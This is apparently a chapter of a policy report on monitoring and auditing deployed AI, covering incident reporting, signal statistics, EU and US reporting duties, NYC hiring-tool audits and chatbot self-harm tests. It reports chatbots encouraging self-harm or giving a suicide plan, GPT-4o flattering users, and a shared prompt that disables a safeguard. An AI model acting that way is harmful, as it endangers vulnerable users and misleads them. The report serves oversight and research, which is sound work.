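Monitoring means repeatedly measuring a deployed system and its effects. It can reveal problems that tests before release missed, but only if evidence of harm reaches someone who can recognise it and act. Figures on use matter for all three harms, because a count of injuries or refusals is hard to interpret without the number of people exposed.

### From a harmful event to a decision

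Suppose a chatbot encourages a man to hurt himself. The conversation leaves a trace in the company's logs, and his sister may find it on his phone and complain. Software or a member of staff classifies the case. An analyst adds it to similar ones and compares the total with a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs whether or not people use the chatbot. If the total looks too high, the analyst reports it to someone who can change the product. The evidence can disappear at any step:

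| Step | Who usually holds the evidence | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The user and people close to him | Nobody connects the injury with the chatbot |
| Trace | The company that runs the product; relatives who find the chat | The user deletes the chat, or his family cannot unlock his phone |
| Classification | The company's software and reviewers | A classifier rates the chat as harmless, or staff file the complaint under "poor answer" |
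| Aggregation | The company's analysts | Each company sees only its own few cases |
| Comparison with a base rate | Health agencies have injury statistics; the company has user numbers | Nobody has both |
| Report | The company's managers and lawyers | They fear a lawsuit or do not know where to send it |
| Response | Managers and regulators | Nobody has decided in advance what number requires action |

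These losses multiply. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a month encourage self-harm. If the company keeps logs of 80 per cent of them, its classifier flags half of those, and reviewers label half of the flagged ones correctly, the analyst sees 200. If a better classifier flags 75 per cent the following month, the analyst sees 300, and the problem appears to have grown by half although the chatbot has not changed.

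Evidence of discrimination is often missing from the start because a rejected applicant cannot see how the model treated anyone else. The employer has the applications and the software company has the model, and each may tell an investigator to ask the other, as happened in the Workday case. Electricity meters and air monitors provide better evidence of pollution, but they do not show which model was running.

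The comparison with a base rate requires data from several organisations. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) therefore proposes that governments link information on which products contain a model, how people use those products, and what harm follows. Companies have little reason to combine these data voluntarily, because the details could help competitors.

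### What practitioners told NIST

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, collected the difficulties that people who monitor AI encounter. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and a larger one with 157 participants. (These figures add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of over 250.) They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements into six categories of monitoring and did the same with excerpts from the papers. The examples in this table are invented:

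| Category | Main question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A lending model becomes less accurate after interest rates rise |
| Operational | Does the infrastructure provide consistent service? | Crisis referrals fail on some servers |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and useful to people? | Loan officers stop questioning its scores |
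| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Users share a prompt that disables a safeguard |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | A companion app fails to remind children to take breaks |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Hundreds of banks begin refusing more applicants from one group |

Rao and colleagues found three main difficulties with monitoring large-scale impacts: there are no widely used measures of whether a system benefits people, developers struggle to follow the effects of open-weight models, and incident logs deal poorly with diffuse harm. In a paper the report quotes, Paeth and colleagues ask how such logs could capture harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". The invented lender whose one-point gap in approval rates led to 100,000 extra refusals is an example of this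 kind of harm.

The workshops are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how often monitoring fails. The report also covers only AI systems and the components they interact with directly, so it leaves out society-wide indicators, such as suicide rates, where some of the slow harms would eventually appear.

### Studying conversations without reading them

A company with a billion users cannot have staff read every conversation, and most users would object if it did. Anthropic's tool Clio lets analysts study how people use a model without reading every conversation. A language model summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries together. The model then describes each group without private details, and Clio hides groups below a minimum size. An analyst might learn that many people are asking for help with a divorce, but not who they are.

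This kind of analysis can reveal uses that testers did not expect, such as the growth in requests for personal advice that OpenAI noticed in 2025. It can also show whether a known problem is becoming more common. However, Tamkin and colleagues, who developed Clio, acknowledge that it cannot determine for certain what a user intends. Someone who asks about a dangerous dose may be a nurse, a novelist or a person in danger. They also warn that findings about one company's users may not apply to another's, and that chat data do not directly show the full effects on society. For example, chat logs usually do not record whether a user was later injured.

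Rao and colleagues also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. If a tool hid every group of fewer than 500 people, an analyst would never see 12 users whom a chatbot was encouraging to die. A company therefore needs a separate classifier that examines individual conversations for rare and severe failures.

### Complaints and incident databases

Users can report harm that software misses, but many will not. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, people may not know they can report a problem, or may find it too much trouble. One workshop participant expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy users to reply. Satisfied users can also mislead a company, as they did when they rewarded GPT-4o for flattery. Someone dependent on a chatbot may rate it highly.

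Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents from public sources. The best-known collections include the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each uses its own criteria, so their totals are not comparable. They also depend heavily on journalists, so they are likely to include a death that leads to a lawsuit but miss a thousand unexplained loan refusals.

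According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), documented AI incidents are increasing. Secure Privacy, a software company, gives the report's figures as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. That could mean that AI became more harmful, that more people used it, or that more journalists looked for problems. If the number of users doubled over the same period, incidents per user fell by about 22 per cent. The total also does not measure the amount of harm, because a single incident can be anything from one wrong answer to a biased system that affected 200,000 people.

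The databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong. One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure exists, and a developer can then search its own logs for other cases like it.

### How drug regulators find signals

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete voluntary reports for decades. A doctor who suspects that a drug injured a patient can report it, but many don't, and the regulator may not know how many people took the drug. Because the regulator can't calculate a rate of injury from these reports, it checks whether one kind of injury makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug.

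In this invented example, a regulator has 1,000 reports about a new drug and 200,000 about all other drugs:

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other problems |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 198,000 |

The reporting odds ratio is

(a/b) / (c/d) = (40/960) / (2,000/198,000) ≈ 4.1

The odds that a report concerns liver injury are about four times as high for the new drug as for the others. To check for chance, an analyst calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval by multiplying and dividing the ratio by

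e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)) ≈ 1.38

which gives a range from 3.0 to 5.7. An analyst would commonly treat this as a signal because the whole range is above 1. A signal is a reason to read the case reports and begin a proper study. It does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of liver injury, or that it causes any.

Some kinds of under-reporting don't change the ratio. If doctors report only 5 per cent of all problems with all drugs, all four numbers shrink by the same proportion and the ratio stays the same. It also stays the same if doctors report every problem with the new drug twice as often, because a and b both double.

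The ratio becomes misleading when people report a particular drug and injury together unusually often or rarely. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about the new drug and liver injury, and doctors begin to report three times as many of these cases. Then a rises to 120 and the ratio to 12.4, although the drug has not injured any more people. If doctors instead decide that the injury is too well known to report, and a falls to 10, the ratio drops to 1.0 and the signal disappears. Publicity about an older drug can also hide the signal. If it raised c from 2,000 to 8,000, the ratio for the new drug would again be about 1.0.

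An AI regulator could use the same formula, with a chatbot in place of the drug and self-harm in place of liver injury. But the lawsuits against OpenAI have made many people aware of a possible link between ChatGPT and suicide, which may make them more likely to report such cases. The extra reports would inflate the ratio for ChatGPT. They could also hide a more dangerous companion app, because reports about ChatGPT would be part of the app's comparison group.

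Under-reporting would probably be more uneven than it is for drugs. A doctor knows what she prescribed, but a coroner may never learn which apps a dead person used. Some companion apps may also attract lonelier users, so reports about those apps would include more self-harm even if the apps did nothing to encourage it. Chatbots change more often than drugs, so a useful report would need the date and, if possible, the model version. The method would be nearly useless for detecting discrimination, because most victims would not know they had anything to report.

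Even so, a shared reporting form would be cheap, and it could draw attention to an unexpected problem in one product. The response to reports matters as much as the statistics. Stein and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration can act on its monitoring by adding a warning to a drug or removing it from the market. They also cite evidence that incident reporting in healthcare works best when a report leads to standard corrective action.

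### Field studies and population statistics

In a field study, researchers observe a system in ordinary use and record what happens to people. For example, a bank could introduce a lending model in half its branches, chosen at random, and compare approvals, repayments and officers' decisions with those in the other half. This would show the combined effect of the model and the people who use it, which logs alone cannot show. But field studies are slow. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that months can pass before an organisation approves even a study that is exempt from the usual rules on research with people.

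Population statistics, such as death registers and lending records, include people who never complained. Many US mortgage lenders already have to report applicants' race and whether they received a loan. National records cover enough applicants to reveal even a one-percentage-point gap in approval rates. But most such records do not show whether a model influenced the decision, so a regulator could see that a gap had widened but not whether AI was responsible.

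Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies how much AI is used in each region and industry, then compare usage with social and economic outcomes. This could detect large effects, but not a small change in the suicide rate. Regions where many people use AI may also be richer or younger, which could produce a misleading correlation.

### What companies publish

Companies could fill some of these gaps by publishing what they find. *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (Partnership on AI, 2026), from a non-profit whose founders include several large technology companies, reviewed how 13 organisations document the effects of their models. According to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026), the 13 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the reviewers examined more than 150 documents for evidence of 19 activities.

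They grouped these activities into four practices. On sharing information about use, the leading companies had made significant progress since 2025. They had made moderate progress on the other three: research on social impacts, user feedback, and reporting incidents and policy violations. The rest of the field had made only limited progress on incidents. Its progress on research and feedback was moderate. (For usage information, the report's summary rates the rest "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.)

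The public therefore knows more than before about what people do with AI, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, and some voluntarily disclose security incidents, but Partnership on AI found that providers often overlook broader harm to users and society. They also prioritize feedback about security. They report environmental impacts in different ways, which makes comparison difficult.

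The review measured progress in public documentation, so a company with poor ratings may still have good internal monitoring. But voluntary reporting of incidents is likely to be weak, especially when the information would damage the company. For example, a company facing dozens of lawsuits would give the plaintiffs useful evidence if it published how often its chatbot encouraged self-harm. Participants in the NIST workshops also mentioned the lack of incentives to report incidents.

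### Duties to monitor and report

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and what they are doing about them. The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them as follows:

| Incident, or reasonable suspicion of a causal link | Deadline |
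|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Until it resolves the incident, the provider must send an update every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after that.

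The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

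Separate duties apply to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Article 72 requires them to monitor their systems according to a written plan, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but they will have little effect until the classification rules apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

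Older systems may stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. For example, if a company starts selling a hiring tool before December 2027, the rules will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

Once Article 73 takes effect, a provider will have to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its AI system and the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a limit of 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests. Large-scale discrimination might count as a widespread infringement.

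The reasonable-likelihood standard helps because nobody has to prove causation before reporting. But the provider makes the initial judgement, and a company that denies its product causes harm may also deny that a link is likely. The deadlines also start only when someone becomes aware of the incident, and a lender that never compares approval rates between groups may never notice discrimination. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that one incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

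US states have adopted narrower duties. California will require operators of companion chatbots to report the number of crisis referrals each year, but not the number of injuries. Another California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The definition mainly covers catastrophic risks, stolen models and loss of control, so a suicide after conversations with a chatbot would not normally count.

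### Is monitoring itself a harm?

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political opinions. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) supports more monitoring but warns that government scanning of these conversations limits political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. A system that looks for suicidal users could later be used to find dissidents. Removing names may not be enough to keep users anonymous, since the times and details of their activity can identify them.

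Surveillance could also harm the people it is meant to protect. A teenager who thinks a stranger may read her messages might stop confiding in a chatbot without turning to anyone else. False alarms would also expose many other users' private messages. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and staff read every flagged conversation, they would read the messages of about 1.2 million of these people a week.

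One reply to the privacy objection is that companies already store and process these conversations, so how much more monitoring intrudes depends on who else sees them and what happens as a result. A tool such as Clio can give a regulator totals without transcripts. Researchers can also ask volunteers to donate conversations, as WildChat's users did, although people with embarrassing or painful conversations may be less willing to take part. Stein and Dunlop also mention monitoring only high-risk industries and businesses that use autonomous agents.

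The privacy objection is much weaker for pollution and lending than for self-harm. A regulator can measure pollution without seeing any conversations, and can check a bank's lending decisions using records the bank already has to keep. For self-harm, a reasonable compromise would be for software to detect danger and improve the chatbot's reply without alerting a human, while regulators receive only totals. Investigators could read full transcripts after a death or serious injury, with permission from the user or the family. This would miss some cases but avoid routine human surveillance of everyone else.

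### Why developers of open-weight models see least

What a developer can observe depends on where the model runs:

| How people use the model | Who can observe its use | What the developer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| In the developer's own app | The developer | Conversations and feedback |
| In another company's app, on the developer's servers | The app company and the developer | Requests and replies, within the limits of privacy agreements |
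| As an open-weight model on rented cloud servers | The app company and, to some extent, the cloud host | Usually nothing |
| As an open-weight model on a private computer | The computer's owner | Usually nothing |

If OpenAI had published the parameters of the GPT-4o update that flattered users, thousands of companies could have run their own copies, and each would have seen only a fraction of the complaints. Some would also have trained their copies further, so a complaint about one copy might not have applied to the others.

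The number of downloads is a poor substitute for usage data, because one download might serve a million customers and another might never be used. Without knowing how many people use the model, a developer cannot turn ten reports of harm into a rate or compare them with a base rate. Companies that build on the model could send reports to the developer, but they may have promised their own customers confidentiality. Partnership on AI found that practical difficulties with existing guidance on reporting the effects of open models reduce the amount of reporting.

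Running a model privately also has a benefit, since nobody else can read the conversations. Developers could preserve that privacy and still learn something by asking cloud hosts and large app companies for totals, such as the number of users and serious complaints for each model. These totals would not include use on private computers, so an open-weight model with few reported incidents may be safe, or its harms may have gone unseen.

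## What independent audits can show

A company that monitors its own product chooses what to count and whom to tell, and an audit takes away some of those choices. An auditor from outside the team that built the system checks a chosen sample against stated criteria and reports findings that someone else has to respond to. For a bank, the criterion might be a minimum ratio between the approval rates of any two groups, and the sample might be every application from one year. If the ratio falls below the minimum, the bank has to explain the gap or fix it.

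An audit may achieve little if nobody checks whether its recommendations were followed. In 2023, New York State's auditors recommended changes to how New York City's government uses AI. In a follow-up, they found that the city had made only some of those changes (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

### Four audit designs

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
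|---|---|---|
| Paired test: two applications that differ only in one attribute, such as the name | Whether the attribute changes the model's answer | How often this affects real applicants |
| Analysis of real decisions by group | Whether groups fare differently in practice | Whether the model caused the gap |
| Scripted account: the auditor poses as a user | What the product says to such a user | How many real users get similar replies, and whether the replies hurt them |
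| Inspection of records and processes | What the company knew, and whether staff followed its procedures | Whether those procedures prevent harm |

Auditors can learn more by combining designs. If a bank's records show a gap between groups, auditors can use a paired test to check whether changing an applicant's name changes the model's score, and an inspection to check whether loan officers followed the scores. For pollution, inspectors can compare a company's fuel and meter records with its permits.

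Tests of chatbots often use scripted accounts. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, invented a 13-year-old who was struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44 per cent of the time, including a step-by-step suicide plan. That percentage depends on which questions the testers chose.

### What auditors can see

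*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests to a system and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its parameters, so the auditor can attack the model more effectively, study how it works or train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. The paper argues that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone, and that auditors should disclose what access they had.

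Even black-box results depend on how the auditor reaches the model. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) tested five models on the 30 suicide questions from RAND's earlier study. Each model was asked each question 100 times on its public website and 100 times through its API, the connection that other companies use to build products on a model. The models answered the riskiest questions directly in 4.6 per cent of cases on the websites and 24.8 per cent through the API. The websites may add filters and instructions that the API lacks. An auditor who tested only the website would therefore learn little about a video game whose characters use the same model through the API.

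For discrimination and self-harm, the most valuable access is to outcome data, meaning records of what happened to people. The internals of a bank's lending model might reveal a proxy for race, but not whether loan officers follow the model's scores. An auditor with the bank's decisions and the applicants' race could measure the racial gap in approval rates without seeing the model, but would need the other kinds of access to find the cause.

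Outcome data on self-harm are scarce. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. A scripted test could not produce this figure, because it concerns real users. But it relies on teenagers' memories and on what they consider encouragement. An auditor with permission to read their conversations could check both.

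### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit on its website, and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

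In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways.

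An employer with no posted audit might therefore not use such a tool, might have decided its tool is exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Nobody could calculate what share of covered employers obeyed the law, because nobody knew how many it covered.

The published results may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted reports were below the four-fifths mark of 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. The auditors gave impressions rather than counts, but their clients had an obvious motive to withhold poor results. The fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a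 year, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a much more expensive lawsuit.

Selective publication can make audit results look much better overall than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get bad results. If 20 of the employers with good results publish them and only one with a bad result does, about 95 per cent of the published audits will be favourable.

### What the published audits contained

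Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study, which found that low ratios were rare, because each audit reports ratios for many groups and the later collection was larger.

Many of the ratios were unreliable. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If an auditor knows the race of some applicants but not others, a group's true selection rate must lie between

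selected ÷ (known + missing) and (selected + missing) ÷ (known + missing)

where "selected" and "known" count the applicants known to belong to the group, and "missing" counts everyone whose race is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 450 of 1,000 Black applicants and half of the white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, and the race of another 200 people is unknown. If all 200 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 450 ÷ 1,200, or 37.5 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.08.

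Under this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent. The audits therefore do not show that most tools are biased, but many could not rule out bias.

The law's measure for tools that score candidates is another weakness. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median, although employers may interview only the top scorers. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews the top 100, and 75 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.33.

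The rules allow auditors to use test data instead of real decisions when there are too few real applications, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on test data. Some auditors gave imaginary applicants random scores, which don't measure how the tool treats anyone. Employers can also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an audit may include little or no data from the employer that posts it.

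The required audits also leave out age and disability, which are central to the lawsuit against Workday. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists the law's demographic categories, ratios and data reliability among the issues that need attention, even though it was written by people who work for a company that sells these audits.

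### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

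The department relied on complaints, but applicants often can't tell whether a tool scored them. Even applicants who suspected that one had might not have been able to reach the department. When the state's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent never got through to it.

The department has agreed to make most of the changes the Comptroller recommended. It also has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a data analysis division. In November, the law firm WilmerHale warned clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that it expects tougher enforcement, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The law's poor early record may therefore be due more to weak enforcement and employers' discretion than to the limits of what a mandatory audit could achieve.

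### Audits of chatbots for self-harm risk

In September 2026, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo et al., 2026) tested 17 chatbots by running the same script 150 times with each. In the script, the user mentioned suicidal thoughts, refused suggestions of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. All 17 chatbots initially recommended help, nearly always in their first reply. An audit that checked only for the referral required by California's companion chatbot law would have passed all of them.

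Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the user's first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten refusals. The chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. When chatbots urged the user to get help, they asked what was preventing it in only 2 per cent of replies.

But persistence is not a simple measure of safety. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7 per cent of replies. The Claude models rarely repeated their referrals but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, so an auditor could measure this behaviour precisely and still not know what to require. Their tests also used an API without added instructions,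 and Cantor and colleagues' results suggest that consumer apps could behave differently.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots in conversations of up to ten turns with simulated users who had particular vulnerabilities. These users respond to what the chatbot says, as real people do, which makes the test more realistic than a fixed script. But each chatbot then faces a slightly different conversation, so comparisons are less exact.

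Auditors can also make their findings easier to act on. The rating form for VERA-MH, the suicide-risk benchmark, identifies the first item that led to a bad rating, according to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. A developer then knows which part of the reply to fix.

### Audit rules in the EU and US states

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo audits of their compliance with it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that European and American laws are often vague about what it means to "audit" an AI system. The EU AI Act lets providers of hiring and credit systems assess their own compliance, so its rules for these high-risk systems will not necessarily produce independent audits.

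California has adopted what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. On 10 September 2026, the governor also signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. Operators will have to assess the risks to children before they release new or substantially changed chatbots (Brinsa, 2026, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*).

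Other states have taken different approaches. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to tell people about its use. Colorado repealed its broad AI Act in May and replaced it with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

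Colorado's rules were still in draft in late October, and companies were arguing about which tools the rules should cover. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to narrow a presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. A broad presumption would leave employers less of the discretion that undermined Local Law 144, but it could also burden companies whose software has little effect on decisions. Technology companies were similarly trying to exempt some of their key products from chatbot laws, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026).

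### Would better rules fix the problems?

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have no financial stake in the result, but one who reports bad ratios might not be hired again. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool, which could be because the auditor was lenient or because clients hid the failures.

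Accreditation could help by setting minimum standards, such as a ban on random test data, and by excluding auditors who ignore them. Auditors would still have an incentive to please the client. A regulator could remove that incentive by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on all the companies that need an audit.

Researchers whom the company does not pay are more independent, but they take legal and personal risks. In the study by Wright and colleagues, students did not submit job applications, to avoid adverse consequences for themselves, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. A law protecting good-faith research could allow more realistic tests, including ones that use scripted accounts in breach of a company's terms of service. Researchers would still need the company to provide loan decisions and conversation logs, either voluntarily or under a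 separate legal duty.

Employers want protection too, because publishing an audit with bad results can expose them to lawsuits. Immunity from those lawsuits would encourage them to publish but could deprive rejected applicants of their best evidence. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would post them all in one place. Employers could then no longer quietly withhold a bad result, if the regulator knew which of them needed an audit.

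Narrow metrics are easier to fix. A law could cover more groups and require auditors to use the same cut-off the employer uses. But with more metrics to choose from, an auditor could select the favorable ones, so the law would have to specify in advance which metrics to use.

Updates are harder to deal with, because an audit describes the version it examined. In November 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated the risk to teenagers who use chatbots for such support as "unacceptable". Meta replied that the tests came before important safety updates (Education Week, 2025). That may have been true, but only a new test could show whether the updates worked. Nepal and colleagues compared consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in all five the newer version stopped making referrals sooner.

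The hiring audits had the same problem. They often gave no version number, so Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether the tool or the applicants caused a change in the ratios from 2023 to 2024. Some companies replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Repeating an audit after each update is practical for scripted tests, since a computer can run 150 conversations quickly. It is much less practical for outcomes such as loan approvals, because an auditor needs about 1,500 applicants from each group to reliably detect a difference between approval rates of 60 and 55 per cent. A lender that receives 500 applicants from each group a month would take three months to reach that number, and if the model changed every month, no version would have enough applicants. The auditor could combine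 the versions, but the average might then hide a serious gap in one of them.

A reasonable compromise would be to rerun the scripts after every change, label each decision with the model version that produced it, and analyse outcomes once or twice a year. Repeating the tests only after "substantial" changes would save money, but someone other than the company would have to define "substantial". Otherwise the company could avoid an audit by calling a change minor, just as a New York employer can by deciding that its hiring tool is exempt.

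## What evidence from earlier models can and cannot show

By the time auditors have enough data on one version of a model, its developer may be about to release the next. How much the old version's record helps auditors judge the new one depends on how similar the two versions are and on the harm in question.

### What makes two models similar?

An assessor can compare two models in at least six respects. The differences in the last column are invented:

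| Respect | What to compare | A difference that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data, reward signals and later adjustments | The new model learned partly from users' ratings |
| Behaviour on the same tests | Replies to each scenario, as well as the total score | Both models pass 90 per cent of the scenarios but fail different ones |
| Safeguards | Filters, system prompts and crisis referrals | A filter prevented most harm from the old model, and the new product lacks it |
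| Users | Age, health and reasons for using the product | Programmers used the old model, and teenagers will use the new one |
| Product | Memory, voice, tools and human checks | Loan officers reviewed the old model's scores, but the new model decides alone |
| Scale | Numbers of users and of companies sharing the model | One employer used the old model, and a thousand will use the new one |

Two models can be alike in ways that matter for one harm but not for another. If they run on the same chips and write replies of the same length, the old model's energy use is a good guide to the new one's, even if their personalities are very different. For lending, it may matter more that the same bank uses both models than that the same company developed them.

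The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines a "similar model" as one with materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. Propensities are what a model tends to do, such as flatter people, and affordances are what its setting allows it to do, such as browse the web. The definition does not mention users, although the Code elsewhere lists their number as a source of risk.

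Similar capability scores are not enough to show that evidence from an earlier model applies to a new one, because they measure what a model can do, and harm from ordinary use depends largely on what it does by default. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well on most of OpenAI's fixed question sets but still flattered people who needed a frank answer. Hiring bias changed direction between older and newer models, and nobody could have predicted that from the models' mathematics scores.

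Even a score on the relevant test can mislead. Suppose two chatbots each pass 90 of 100 scenarios about self-harm. The ten scenarios that the first fails account for 0.1 per cent of real conversations with distressed users, and the ten that the second fails account for 5 per cent. The scores are equal, but the second chatbot would fail such users 50 times as often.

It is also hard to predict whether greater capability will increase or reduce the harm. A more capable chatbot may be better at noticing when a user hints at suicide. But it may also be more persuasive, or so engaging that people spend more time with it.

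### Turning a past record into an estimate

Suppose reviewers confirmed that an earlier chatbot encouraged self-harm in 20 of 10 million conversations, and found that its successor did so in none of 10,000 realistic tests. Encouragement counts as the harm here because simulated users cannot be injured and reviewers can observe encouragement in both records.

If harms are rare and independent of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With a rate of λ harms per conversation, the probability of y harms in n conversations is

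e^(−λn) × (λn)^y ÷ y!

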